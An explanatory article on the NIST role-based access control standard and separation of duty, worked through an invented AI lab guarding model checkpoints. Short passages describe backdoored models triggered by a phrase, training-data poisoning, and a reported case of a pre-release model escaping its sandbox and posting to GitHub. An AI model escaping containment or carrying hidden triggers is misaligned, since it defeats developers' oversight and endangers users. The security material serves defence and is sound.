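# The NIST role-based access control model and separation of duty in AI development teams

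## What are roles, separation of duty and model checkpoints?

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way of deciding who may do what in a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to job roles, such as payroll clerk or auditor, then assigns each employee the roles their job requires. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized the approach in 1992, according to *Role Based Access Control*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it became an American national standard in 2004. Separation of duty is the older principle that a sensitive task should require more than one person. Both are particularly useful to companies that build AI models, because the most valuable thing many of them own is a set of files, and anyone who can read a file can usually copy it.

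### Weights and checkpoints

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output improves. RAND, a US research institute, calls all the parameters a model learns this way "weights". The weights contain nearly everything training produced, and the program that runs the model is short by comparison. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to behave differently.

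Training can take months, and machines fail along the way, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Developers do this routinely, according to *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne's (2026) study of tampering with AI systems. At each checkpoint, developers also record the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data held back from training. If a run goes wrong, the engineers return to an earlier checkpoint. The company therefore has many copies to guard. A late one may be almost as capable as the finished model, and some were saved before the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

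Access rules take effect when someone requests a file, but they don't control what that person does with the contents afterwards. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described a class of systems that would keep "strings on information" after its release, so that a tax adviser, for example, could use a client's income figures but not pass them to a mailing-list firm. They found such systems rare and the mechanisms incomplete. If an administrator revokes an engineer's permission to read a checkpoint, the engineer can no longer open the stored file but can still use a copy made earlier.

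Owners of some secrets can make a stolen version worthless. A company can change a leaked password, and an army that knows its plan has leaked can draw up another (Saltzer and Schroeder's example). Model weights run as well for a thief as for the developer, so a developer that keeps them as ordinary files on ordinary servers has to prevent copying in the first place. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) distinguishes theft from sabotage and misuse because a stolen copy leaves the developer's control entirely. Special hardware might one day narrow the gap between weights and replaceable secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes devices that could physically enforce protection of the weights.

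### Theft, sabotage and untested release

Theft of weights is the harm that gets the most attention. *AI Security Priorities* argues that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and that the weights are the product of that spending. A thief gets them without paying for the training. Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so the thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists possible thieves from amateur hackers to nation-states, and records no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a developer could have its weights stolen without noticing.

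Sabotage here means altering a model's weights or the data behind them. It includes attacks that make a model less capable, which Banerjee and Aarne call "sabotage", and attacks that plant hidden behavior, which they call "subversion". An example of subversion is a backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure software when a certain phrase appears. Outsiders can carry out some of these attacks by planting text on public websites that developers later collect for training. The data for the later stages of training is mostly private, however, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. That access also lets the attacker study the filters meant to catch bad data.

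How easily a developer would notice sabotage depends on the method. Random noise added to the weights makes the loss jump, which stands out against the values logged at earlier checkpoints. Replacing the whole file with a poisoned model trained elsewhere may cause no such jump. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne favor signing checkpoints and verifying the signature at every stage. A signature is a cryptographic mark that stops matching if the file changes. Sabotage is less final than theft because a developer who discovers it and still has a clean checkpoint can go back to that checkpoint.

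The third harm is release without proper evaluation, which can happen without theft or sabotage. A team in a hurry may put a model on public servers before the safety tests are finished, or after a failed test that nobody followed up. Untested models can also behave unexpectedly inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A day later the company disclosed a separate incident, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Access rules can require a recorded test result and a signature before deployment, but they can't ensure that the tests are good.

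Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds: unauthorized reading of information, unauthorized modification, and denial of use, where an intruder keeps others from using their own data. Theft of weights belongs to the first kind and sabotage to the second. Denial of use matters less here because outages immediately cost a developer money, which gives it a strong reason to prevent them. Untested release doesn't fit any of the three very well. The person who deploys the model may hold every permission needed, but somebody else should have completed another step first. A rule that checks only whether the person has permission to deploy will not detect that this step is missing.

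All three harms can come from insiders, people with legitimate access who might misuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder already considered this the biggest complication in a shared computer system. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks on a model's integrity as moderately likely, whether by employees with a grievance or a cause or by recruits of foreign intelligence services. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who work directly with training pipelines and weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports on an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI, which researchers took as a sign that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

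### Permissions, lists and roles

The vocabulary for such controls comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard *Role Based Access Control* (2004). A user is a human being, though ANSI notes that the term could be extended to machines or autonomous agents, which it leaves out for simplicity. An object is any resource under access control, such as a file, a printer or a database record. An operation is a program that does something for the user when it runs, such as reading or deleting. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects, so "read checkpoint 40" is a permission, but "read" or "checkpoint 40" alone is not.

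The direct way to assign permissions is to list who has which. Saltzer and Schroeder define an access control list as a list of those authorized to have access to some object, and an administrator using such lists enters each person separately. RBAC instead assigns permissions to roles, and people can use a role's permissions when they become members of it. ANSI defines a role as a job function that carries some authority and responsibility in an organization.

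An invented company, Fernhill, will serve as the example from here on. It trains large AI models, keeps their checkpoints in its own storage, and sells access to the finished models over the internet. It has seven roles:

- Researcher: runs models through an internal service.
- Training Engineer: reads and writes checkpoints.
- Evaluator: records the results of safety tests.
- Release Approver: signs a release.
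- Infrastructure Operator: deploys weights to the servers that run them.
- Security Administrator: assigns roles to people.
- Auditor: reads the logs of what everyone did.

Suppose Fernhill has twelve Training Engineers and five checkpoint stores, and each engineer must be able to read and write in every store, which takes ten permissions per person. With individual lists, the administrator maintains 12 × 10 = 120 entries. With a role, the administrator maintains 22 entries, ten for the role's permissions and twelve for its members. In general, if *u* people need the same *p* permissions, individual lists take *u* × *p* entries and a role takes *u* + *p*. Adding a sixth store would add 24 entries to the individual lists and two to the role.

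The more important difference appears when an engineer moves to another team. The administrator removes one role membership instead of finding ten entries on individual lists, where missing one would leave the engineer with access to checkpoints unrelated to the new job. NIST gives much the same reason for RBAC's success, saying that setting access for each user individually is costly and prone to error, whereas roles follow the organization's existing structure. A 2010 study by the research firm RTI International, which NIST cites, found that most users in enterprises of 500 or more were by then working under RBAC.

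Roles have drawbacks. An administrator who adds the wrong permission to Training Engineer gives it to twelve people at once. Roles with fewer members save less bookkeeping, and a company where every role has one member saves almost none. A role only groups permissions, so nothing described so far prevents one Fernhill employee from holding all seven roles.

### Least privilege and separation of duty

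Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles for designing protection systems guide who should have access to what. The first, least privilege, is that each user and program should have only the access needed for the task. The military "need to know" rule is an example. Their main argument was that narrow access limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

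The principle explains why a Researcher at Fernhill works through an internal service. Someone studying how a model answers questions needs its answers, and can get them without access to the file of weights. The service returns text, and a disgruntled Researcher can do much less harm with text than with a checkpoint.

Least privilege can't restrict access that a job requires. Training Engineers, for example, need to read and write checkpoints. If one job at Fernhill covered testing a model, approving it and putting it on the servers, it would require access for all three tasks, and an employee could release an untested model without exceeding that access. Fernhill could address this by dividing the job into separate roles.

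That is the second principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. They credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that takes two keys is more robust and more flexible than a lock that takes one. This is because, once the lock is shut, the owner can keep the keys apart and make different people or organizations responsible for them. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is ..." to expose what is inside. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as does a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. A two-key lock loses this protection if one person holds both keys.

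Banks and armies had long practiced separation of duty as the "two-man rule". According to *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, Saltzer and Schroeder seem to have been the first to write about it in computer security. The paper also gives a general form, in which a separation-of-duty policy requires at least *k* different people to complete a sensitive task of *n* steps, where *k* is no larger than *n*. The policy protects against people acting alone, but *k* people who conspire can still complete the task.

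The standard example of separation of duty is how a company buys goods. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney described it in 1987, when they compared military security policy, which had concentrated on secrecy, with what businesses need, which is above all protection against fraud and error. First, someone places an order and records its details. When the invoice arrives, someone records it and checks it against the order. Someone then verifies that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and finally someone authorizes the payment. A clerk who could do all four steps could order from a friend's firm, confirm the delivery of goods that never existed, and pay for them, and the computer records would all still agree with each other.

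The four steps do not require four people. Li and colleagues suggest that the person who places the order might well record the invoice too, and that a sensible policy could require at least three people overall, with different people ordering and paying. The first requirement does not guarantee the second, because Ann could order the goods and authorize the payment while Bob records the invoice and Carol checks the delivery.

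Clark and Wilson also explained why software alone cannot do this work. A computer normally has no sensors in the warehouse, so it cannot check directly that its records match the world. Companies check this indirectly, by having different people carry out different parts of an operation. Similarly, Fernhill's database can store an entry saying that a model passed its safety tests whether or not anybody ran them. The entry is more reliable when the person who made it is not the person waiting to deploy the model.

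The paper led to a workshop that October at Bentley College in Massachusetts. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the sponsors included an institute of the National Bureau of Standards, the agency that soon became NIST.

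## Where did the NIST model come from, and what does it require?

Roles were in use before anyone had a theory of them. Some banking systems of the 1970s controlled access by role without using the word, according to *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007), by Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu. *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, by Li, Byun and Bertino, traces the idea in the research literature to database security papers from 1988 and 1990 that used roles to group permissions and make them easier to manage.

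### From a conference paper to a national standard

In October 1992, five years after the Bentley College workshop, NIST computer scientists Ferraiolo and Kuhn presented a general model of RBAC at a security conference in Baltimore. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued that RBAC was more central to the security needs of non-military systems than discretionary access control, in which whoever controls a file may decide who else can use it. Under discretionary control, a Training Engineer at Fernhill who saves a checkpoint could share it with a friend on another team. Under RBAC, the friend gets access only if an administrator assigns them a role that includes that access.

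The 1992 model already included role hierarchies and constraints such as separation of duty, according to NIST's *RBAC Library*. IBM, Sybase, Siemens and others began developing products based on it in 1994. In 1996, Ravi Sandhu, Edward Coyne, Hal Feinstein and Charles Youman published a family of models, now known as RBAC96, in which sessions were a fundamental concept. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had arranged roles in a tree, but RBAC96 allowed any partial order, so a senior role could inherit permissions from several junior ones.

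Vendors were by then selling role-based products without agreeing on what the term meant, and NIST started work on a standard to settle it. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn presented the first draft at a workshop in Berlin in July 2000. It had four levels of increasing capability:

- Flat RBAC covered users, roles and permissions.
- Hierarchical RBAC added role hierarchies.
- Constrained RBAC added separation of duty.
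- Symmetric RBAC added permission-role review, which lets an administrator look up which permissions belong to which roles.

Trent Jaeger and Jonathon Tidswell published a rebuttal in the same proceedings. According to Li, Byun and Bertino's summary, Jaeger and Tidswell doubted that the model would be useful when it left so many decisions to implementers without guidance. They also argued that the levels above the first did not build on each other, since a company can want separation of duty without a role hierarchy. They wanted the standard to cover administration as well, meaning who may change roles and how.

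The drafters accepted the second point and replaced the ordered levels with components that a vendor can combine. They left out administration. Li, Byun and Bertino think they were right to do so, because researchers had not agreed on how administration should work, but the omission matters to a company like Fernhill, whose Security Administrator can assign every other role.

A second version appeared in August 2001, and that October the drafters submitted it to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which develops standards for ANSI's approval. A public review over the following weeks brought comments from one of the committee's technical groups and led to some substantive changes. ANSI approved the result as INCITS 359-2004 on February 3, 2004, though NIST's project page gives February 11 as the date of adoption.

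### Core RBAC

The standard's compulsory part, core RBAC, starts from four sets: *USERS*, *ROLES*, *OPS* (operations) and *OBS* (objects). Permissions combine the last two. In the formal definition a permission is a set of operation-object pairs, but the standard's commands for granting and checking access handle one pair at a time, such as (read, store 3), and the example below does the same. Two relations connect the sets:

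UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES

PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES

UA, user assignment, is a list of pairs recording who holds which role. PA, permission assignment, is a list of pairs recording which role has which permission (*PRMS* is the set of permissions). Both are many-to-many, so one person can hold several roles and one role can have several members. No third relation links users to permissions directly. For any role *r*, two functions read off its members and its permissions:

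assigned_users(r) = {u : (u, r) ∈ UA}

assigned_permissions(r) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA}

The standard's commands update UA and assigned_users separately, although either can be derived from the other. Li, Byun and Bertino objected that two records of the same fact can become inconsistent. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that they included the functions to make the model easier to read, and that developers may store the data however they like.

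A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of their roles in it. If session_users(s) is the owner of session *s*, the active roles must satisfy

session_roles(s) ⊆ {r : (session_users(s), r) ∈ UA}

and the permissions available in the session are the union of what those roles have:

avail_session_perms(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), taken over every r in session_roles(s)

Suppose Priya at Fernhill is both a Training Engineer and an Evaluator. The Training Engineer role has ten permissions, to read and write in each of five checkpoint stores. Give the Evaluator role two, to read the test-results database and to append to it. Priya opens a session to record some results and activates only Evaluator:

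session_roles(s) = {Evaluator}

avail_session_perms(s) = {(read, test results), (append, test results)}

If Priya tries to read from store 3, the system runs the CheckAccess function, which checks whether at least one of her active roles has the permission (read, store 3). None does, so the system refuses the request, even though a role she has not activated would allow it. If she activated only Training Engineer, she would have 10 permissions. With both roles active, she would have 10 + 2 = 12. If the two roles shared a permission, it would count only once.

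Priya can move from two permissions to twelve whenever she likes. The command AddActiveRole checks that the session is hers and she holds the role, but nobody has to approve the change. Sessions therefore limit the damage from a slip or a faulty program while she is doing something else, but they don't restrain Priya herself. Even that limit may disappear if every session starts with all her roles active. Under the ANSI standard, each session begins with a default set of roles, which doesn't have to be small.

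The standard is inconsistent about which permissions Priya has when she has two sessions open. One sentence describes her available permissions as those of the roles active across all her sessions, but the formula and CheckAccess both use only the roles active in a single session. Under the formula, she could have Evaluator active in one session and Training Engineer in the other. She would then have all twelve permissions across the two sessions, although neither session would have more than ten.

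If the Security Administrator removes Priya from the Training Engineer role while she has a session open, ANSI also lets the product end the session, switch off the role, or wait for the session to end normally. With the last option, she could go on copying checkpoints after losing the right to open them. Fernhill should find out which option a product uses before buying it.

### What a conforming product must have

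The standard is voluntary. To conform, a product must meet all the core specifications, and its vendor may add any of three other components. Two of these are static separation of duty (SSD), which limits the combinations of roles a user may hold, and dynamic separation of duty (DSD), which limits the combinations a user may activate in a session.

| Component | Status | Choices within it |
|---|---|---|
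| Core RBAC | Compulsory | With or without permission review |
| Role hierarchies | Optional | General (any partial order) or limited (a simpler tree) |
| SSD | Optional | With a hierarchy, the version that takes inheritance into account |
| DSD | Optional | None |

A product can therefore conform without supporting any separation of duty. One Fernhill employee could activate all seven roles in a single session and take a model from training to deployment alone. The core specifications in fact require a conforming product to let a user exercise the permissions of several roles at once. Fernhill can learn very little about the control it most needs from a vendor's statement that a product conforms to INCITS 359, so the purchase contract has to specify SSD, DSD or both.

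The fourth level of the 2000 draft also became an option. Every conforming product must list the members of a role and the roles of a user. Listing the permissions of a role, or all the permissions a user gets through their roles, is an "advanced" feature that vendors may omit. ANSI calls permission review highly desirable but explains that many well-accepted systems lacked it. Without it, Fernhill's Auditor could see that Priya is a Training Engineer, but not that Training Engineers can read store 3. An administrator who had added the wrong permission to that role would struggle to find the mistake.

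The 2004 standard has no audit function either. ANSI's *Requirements for the Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (2011), a separate standard numbered INCITS 459, requires compliant products to have one and to provide ways for two systems to exchange role definitions. It also allows products to implement the components of INCITS 359 only partially. The audit requirement makes INCITS 459 worth citing in a contract for Fernhill, because the Auditor's whole job is to read logs.

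Buyers also probably won't find the standard's commands, such as AddActiveRole, under those names. OASIS, a consortium that writes standards for web services, adopted the ANSI model and terminology in early 2004 but not the programming interfaces. Cover Pages (2004), a news site on such standards, relayed the explanation that the interfaces suited small, special-purpose systems and probably would not work on top of modern operating systems.

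### The dispute over sessions

In late 2007, the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a critique by Li, Byun and Bertino and a reply by Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu. Li, Byun and Bertino made five suggestions. Two concerned role hierarchies and what a senior role inherits, and one was the complaint about duplicate records. The other two concerned sessions and are directly relevant to companies that manage roles in one place and store their files in many others.

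Li, Byun and Bertino wanted to move sessions from the core to an optional component. They were thinking of enterprise security management products, such as IBM Tivoli and SAM Jupiter, which keep a company's roles centrally. When an administrator gives someone a role, the product creates accounts, changes group memberships and edits access lists on the company's other systems. Employees then log in to those systems directly, so the central product doesn't handle their sessions and can't meet the core specifications. Yet the savings from such products were among the strongest arguments for RBAC.

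Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that sessions distinguish RBAC from ordinary user groups. Without sessions, all of a user's roles are active all the time, which can violate least privilege. They agreed that a central product has no sessions of its own, but argued that it meets the standard in combination with the systems it manages. Their example was NIST's Role Control Center, which creates matching groups on each target system. When a user logs in to a target system, it opens a local session containing the groups the center has granted. They added that a later revision of the standard might recognize systems that keep every role active, if enough people wanted it.

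Fernhill works much like the companies in the critique. Its Security Administrator assigns roles in a central directory, and software copies the memberships to the checkpoint stores, the results database and the servers that run finished models. Fernhill would be wrong to reject a good directory because it has no sessions, and Li, Byun and Bertino have the better argument on that narrow point. The reply is more useful for deciding what to require of the checkpoint stores, because an engineer doesn't need access to weights while only recording test results.

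The Role Control Center example doesn't quite provide that, however. The paper describes the local session as containing the groups the center has granted, and doesn't mention the user choosing among them, even though it insists on sessions so that users can activate only some of their roles. A lab that copies this arrangement would satisfy the standard's wording but could still leave every Training Engineer's access active from login to logout. Fernhill should check that each store lets people leave a role inactive.

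Separate systems also limit what rules about sessions can achieve. Priya might have Training Engineer active on a checkpoint store and Evaluator active on the results database without either system detecting the combination. The central directory records which roles she holds but not which she is using. Consistent with this, the standard's requirements that the Role Control Center was reported to meet include the core, general hierarchies and SSD, but not DSD. A lab organized this way should enforce its most important separations in role assignments, where the directory can check them.

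The other suggestion was to allow products in which a user may hold several roles but activate only one at a time. The standard excludes them. According to Li, Byun and Bertino, several existing systems worked this way, including the Informix database and Security-Enhanced Linux. They gave three main reasons for preferring the design:

- It needs no extra mechanism to keep conflicting roles apart within a session. A person who is both a developer and a quality tester can use only one set of permissions at a time.
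- Reviewing it is simpler, because nobody has to consider combinations. For *n* roles there are *n* possible sets of active roles to inspect, against as many as 2ⁿ − 1 if users can combine them freely. With Fernhill's seven roles that is 7 against 127.
- It fails safely. If a job really needs two roles at once, an administrator must create a combined role, which anyone reviewing the list can see. Where users can combine roles, an administrator has to think of each bad combination in advance and forbid it.

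Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu said that, after considerable debate, they deliberately excluded systems that let users activate only one role at a time. In their view, this restriction produces large roles that cover entire jobs, or forces people to log in and out all day. If users can activate several roles at once, administrators can define small roles for particular tasks, and people can activate only the ones they need. Single-role systems might also lead companies to give one person several accounts, which makes it harder to establish who did what.

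Part of this reply doesn't address the critique, because it confuses activating one role at a time with holding only one role. The user in the critique's example holds two. The complaint about constant switching is fair, but how much it matters depends on the work. A Training Engineer who spends most of the day in the checkpoint stores and records a test result twice a week would hardly notice the switching. Someone who moves between roles every few minutes would soon ask for a combined role and would probably get it.

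The critics' design suits Fernhill better for the checkpoint stores, because they hold the company's most valuable files, few roles need them, and a reviewer can check seven cases in an afternoon. Fernhill could get nearly the same result from a conforming product that includes DSD if it put all seven roles into one constraint that stops any session from activating two or more of them. But if someone later created an eighth role and forgot to add it to the constraint, users could activate it in the same session as any of the others. The critics had warned about this kind of failure.

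### The 2012 revision and the standard today

INCITS reaffirmed the 2004 text in 2009 while a task group was considering changes. *RBAC Standard Revision*, NIST's notice inviting organizations to join the group, listed Microsoft, Hitachi Data Systems, Booz Allen Hamilton, the Veterans Health Administration and NIST as members and included an estimate of six to twelve months for the update. NIST gives the dates of the whole effort as 2007 to 2012.

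The new edition, INCITS 359-2012, came out on May 29, 2012. It kept the reference model, the functional specification and the division into core, hierarchies, static constraints and dynamic constraints. Under its revised scope statement, the standard covers only those constraints that the RBAC system can evaluate by itself, namely separation of duty and numerical limits. A companion standard, INCITS 494, published that July, covers rules that depend on outside information.

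The companion responded to criticism that roles are difficult to set up and too rigid for organizations that change quickly. According to ANSI, it covers conditions such as the time of day and lets external policies constrain users, roles, operations and objects. At Fernhill, the 2012 edition can express the rule that nobody may be both Evaluator and Release Approver. A rule that Training Engineers may read checkpoints only during a training run needs something like the companion, because it depends on a fact from another system.

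INCITS reaffirmed the 2012 edition in 2017 and again in 2022. ANSI lists the 2022 reaffirmation as the most recent version, with no amendments or corrections. Under ANSI's procedures, each standard must periodically be reaffirmed, revised or withdrawn, and if the five-year interval holds, the next decision is due in 2027. NIST has archived its RBAC project and no longer supports it. This doesn't affect the standard's status, which INCITS and ANSI decide, but companies can no longer count on an active NIST project to answer questions about the model.

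### What RTI counted

NIST has cited two RTI studies as evidence that its RBAC research produced economic benefits. The first was done in 2001 and published as a NIST planning report in 2002. According to NIST, it attributed 44% of RBAC's economic impact to NIST's research. The second, from December 2010, estimated that the research saved industry $1.1 billion over multiple years.

RTI built the second estimate from benefits per employee at firms that had adopted RBAC. NIST's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) and Role Based Security* lists three sources of savings, which are less employee downtime, more efficient provisioning (setting up people's accounts and access) and more efficient administration of access policy. For example, when a new engineer waits two days for access to the right systems, the firm pays for that downtime and for the administrator's time setting up the access.

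The $1.1 billion is only NIST's share of the benefit from RBAC, but *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359*, an ANSI article promoting the standard, says that RBAC itself has saved industry over $1 billion. The figure is also sixteen years old, and the 44% is about twenty-five. Neither is a good guide to what Fernhill would gain. Savings per employee add up to far less in a lab with a few hundred staff than in a bank with 50,000. NIST also describes the savings as coming on top of the added security, so they don't include the value of preventing the theft of a checkpoint, which would be Fernhill's main reason to adopt the model.

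## How does access accumulate through a role hierarchy?

Roles save administrators work by grouping permissions, and a role hierarchy saves more by letting one role inherit another's permissions. For example, every Fernhill employee needs the staff handbook and the company calendar. Instead of adding those permissions to each of the seven roles, an administrator can add them once to a junior role, Employee, and have the other seven inherit them. ANSI calls hierarchies arguably the most desirable feature beyond the core, but they can also give people access that nobody decided they should have.

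### Seniority as a partial order

Formally, a role hierarchy is a partial order on the set of roles, written ⪰. The statement r₁ ⪰ r₂ means that r₁ is senior to r₂ or that they are the same role. A partial order has three properties, and Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, the paper that introduced RBAC96, explained why each suits roles:

- It is reflexive (r ⪰ r), because a role has its own permissions.
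- It is transitive. If r₁ ⪰ r₂ and r₂ ⪰ r₃, then r₁ ⪰ r₃, so inheritance continues down the whole chain.
- It is antisymmetric. Two different roles can't each be senior to the other, because they would have the same permissions and one would be redundant.

The order is partial because some pairs of roles have no ranking. At Fernhill, for example, neither Evaluator nor Infrastructure Operator is senior to the other.

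Two functions extend the lists of assigned users and assigned permissions to take the order into account:

authorized_users(r) = {u : (u, q) ∈ UA for some q ⪰ r}

authorized_permissions(r) = {p : (p, q) ∈ PA for some q with r ⪰ q}

The authorized users of a role *r* are the members of *r* and of every role above it. Its authorized permissions are those of *r* and of every role below it. A senior role therefore inherits the permissions of its junior roles, and its members count as users of those roles. Li and colleagues pointed out in their critique that the published standard reverses the order in the formula for authorized permissions. Read literally, that formula would give junior roles the permissions of their seniors.

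ANSI recognizes two types of hierarchy. A general hierarchy can be any partial order, so one role may inherit from several others. In a limited hierarchy, each role has at most one immediate junior. Training Engineer and Evaluator could both inherit from Employee in a limited hierarchy, but no role could inherit from both of them.

The formula for limited hierarchies is also wrong. Li and colleagues observed that it allows no more than two levels, and because every role counts as senior or equal to itself, the formula read strictly forbids inheritance altogether. The command for adding a link shows that the drafters meant to limit each role to one direct junior, since it rejects the link if the senior role already has one.

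### Sixteen people who can read the weights

Suppose four of Fernhill's twelve Training Engineers have left, so that eight remain, and the company creates three management roles. Research Lead inherits from Training Engineer, Head of Research inherits from Research Lead, and Chief Scientist inherits from Head of Research. An administrator assigns the permission to read weights only to Training Engineer. If nobody holds two of these roles, the numbers are:

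| Role | Assigned users | Authorized users |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Scientist | 1 | 1 |
| Head of Research | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Research Lead | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Training Engineer | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Sixteen people can read the weights, and half of them were never assigned the Training Engineer role. The role also grants write access, so the same sixteen can alter a checkpoint. If Fernhill hires three more Research Leads, the number rises to nineteen, even if nobody changes who is assigned to Training Engineer or what the role permits.

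Permissions accumulate upward because each role inherits those of the role below it. If Training Engineer has 10 permissions and each management role adds four of its own, Research Lead has 14, Head of Research 18 and Chief Scientist 22. The Chief Scientist has the most access and probably the least reason to open a checkpoint. With inheritance, an attacker who wants the weights can target any of 16 accounts, and the senior people are the easiest to identify from outside.

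### Why an organization chart makes a poor role hierarchy

Fernhill copied its management chain from its organization chart. Sandhu and colleagues and ANSI offer some support for this, since both describe hierarchies as a natural way to reflect lines of authority and responsibility. Goh and Baldwin objected in *Towards a more Complete Model of Role* that an organization diagram shows who reports to whom and is not a role hierarchy. They thought a role's permissions should depend on the processes its holders perform.

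Jonathan Moffett worked out the objection in a 1998 paper on control principles. Moffett and Lupu (1999), in *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control*, summarize it by distinguishing three hierarchies that a company might have in mind:

- Generalization ranks roles by kind. A primary-care physician is a physician, and a physician is a health-care provider.
- Aggregation ranks roles by the activities they are responsible for. Financial control includes financial accounting, which includes accounts payable.
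- Supervision ranks positions by who manages whom, as on an organization chart.

Inheritance suits generalization, because a specialist physician needs whatever every physician needs. It works badly for supervision. In large organizations, a manager who delegates an activity gives someone else full authority to carry it out and gives up the immediate power to do it personally, but keeps the right to take the activity back. The manager then supervises the work, which Moffett and Lupu describe as monitoring, appraising, advising, praising and admonishing, and somebody reviews it afterwards. A Research Lead can do all of this without having a copy of the model weights.

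Inheritance also assumes that managers could do their junior staff's work. Crampton (2003), in *On Permissions, Inheritance and Role Hierarchies*, notes that senior managers may have neither the competence nor the experience to do it. A Head of Research who last ran a training job five years ago could easily overwrite the wrong file.

Matrix management can spread access further because one employee reports to several managers. Goh and Baldwin describe a specialist with three managers, one who decides her salary, one who runs her project and one who handles technical matters. If an engineer who can read checkpoints had three such managers, and each of their roles inherited from hers, all three could read the checkpoints too, including the one who only decides her salary.

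Moffett and Lupu do allow some exceptions, including one for read access. Their control principles protect the integrity of transactions, so a company could reasonably let managers read whatever their staff can read, provided the document is finished. This is sensible for a budget report, but for model weights, reading is the dangerous operation. To cover for absent staff, Moffett and Lupu also suggest letting access pass up one level only, so that an immediate superior can act in an emergency and someone can review the action later. At Fernhill this would give 8 + 5 = 13 readers instead of 16. The standard's hierarchy can't express this limit because it is transitive, so access passes up through every level.

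They also accept that inheritance through the management chain might suit an expert-led organization with a very hands-on boss, which probably describes some AI labs. But if Fernhill's Chief Scientist debugs training runs, the Security Administrator can assign that person the Training Engineer role directly. The assignment then appears on the membership list, where a reviewer can question it.

### Keeping the weights out of management roles

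The simplest remedy at Fernhill is to stop Research Lead from inheriting from Training Engineer, which cuts the number of people who can read the weights from sixteen to eight. The managers still need access to some things, such as the loss curves, the job queue and the computing budget. An administrator can assign those permissions to Research Lead, and the two higher roles will inherit them. The hierarchy then has a separate supervisory branch with permissions for directing work.

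Goh and Baldwin's example of a team leader suggests dividing supervision further. The leader manages both a package of work and people, but some engineers on the team may be contractors, whose work the leader directs without handling their personnel matters. A single role for both kinds of management would also give the leader access to the contractors' personnel records.

Where managers and engineers share many permissions, private roles may be more convenient. Sandhu and colleagues introduced them with the example of a project supervisor who inherits permissions from the test engineer and programmer roles. The test engineers have unfinished work that the supervisor shouldn't see. An administrator creates a role called test engineer′, makes it senior to test engineer, and moves the engineers and their private permissions into it. The supervisor still inherits the permissions left in test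 engineer but not those in test engineer′.

Fernhill could create Training Engineer′ in the same way. It would move the ten checkpoint permissions and the eight engineers into the new role and leave the permission to read loss curves in Training Engineer. Sixteen people could then read the loss curves and eight could read the weights. This works even in a limited hierarchy, because Training Engineer′ and Research Lead each have only one immediate junior. Sandhu and colleagues also suggest capping the shared role at zero members, so that nobody can assign an engineer to it by mistake.

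Private roles increase the total number of roles. To keep a four-role subproject private, Sandhu and colleagues duplicate all four roles. Moffett and Lupu argue that the extra roles offset the permissions that inheritance saved, and that a company wanting to protect every employee's draft documents from superiors would need a private role for each employee. This objection matters little at Fernhill, which has one set of files to protect this way.

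Some systems instead block particular permissions from passing upward. Sandhu and colleagues preferred private roles because, with blocking, the hierarchy diagram no longer accurately shows which permissions each role has. Crampton proposed a more systematic version that labels each permission by direction. An "up" permission passes to more senior roles, a "down" permission to more junior ones, and a "neutral" permission stays with the roles that hold it directly. Fernhill would label reading store 3 as neutral and reading the loss curves as up. It would then need no duplicate roles, but a reviewer would have to check each permission's direction as well as the links between roles. The ANSI model also has no such labels.

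A shallower hierarchy avoids much of this problem. Fernhill can put harmless permissions in common junior roles and keep every permission on weights in roles that no other role inherits from. Moffett and Lupu describe junior roles that have no users and exist only to hold the permissions that several other roles share. The Employee role could be one of these.

A role hierarchy normally lets members of a senior role use the permissions of junior roles and also activate a junior role by itself. *Role Activation Hierarchies* (Sandhu, 1998) separates these two effects. Sandhu's example is a shop where a manager may also work as a cashier, but not at the same time. If Manager inherits from Cashier, anyone acting as a manager also has the cashier's permissions, but without that link an administrator must enroll every manager as a cashier separately. Sandhu therefore adds a second hierarchy for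 activation, which contains every link in the inheritance hierarchy and may contain more. If Manager is linked to Cashier only in the activation hierarchy, managers can activate the Cashier role without having both sets of permissions at once.

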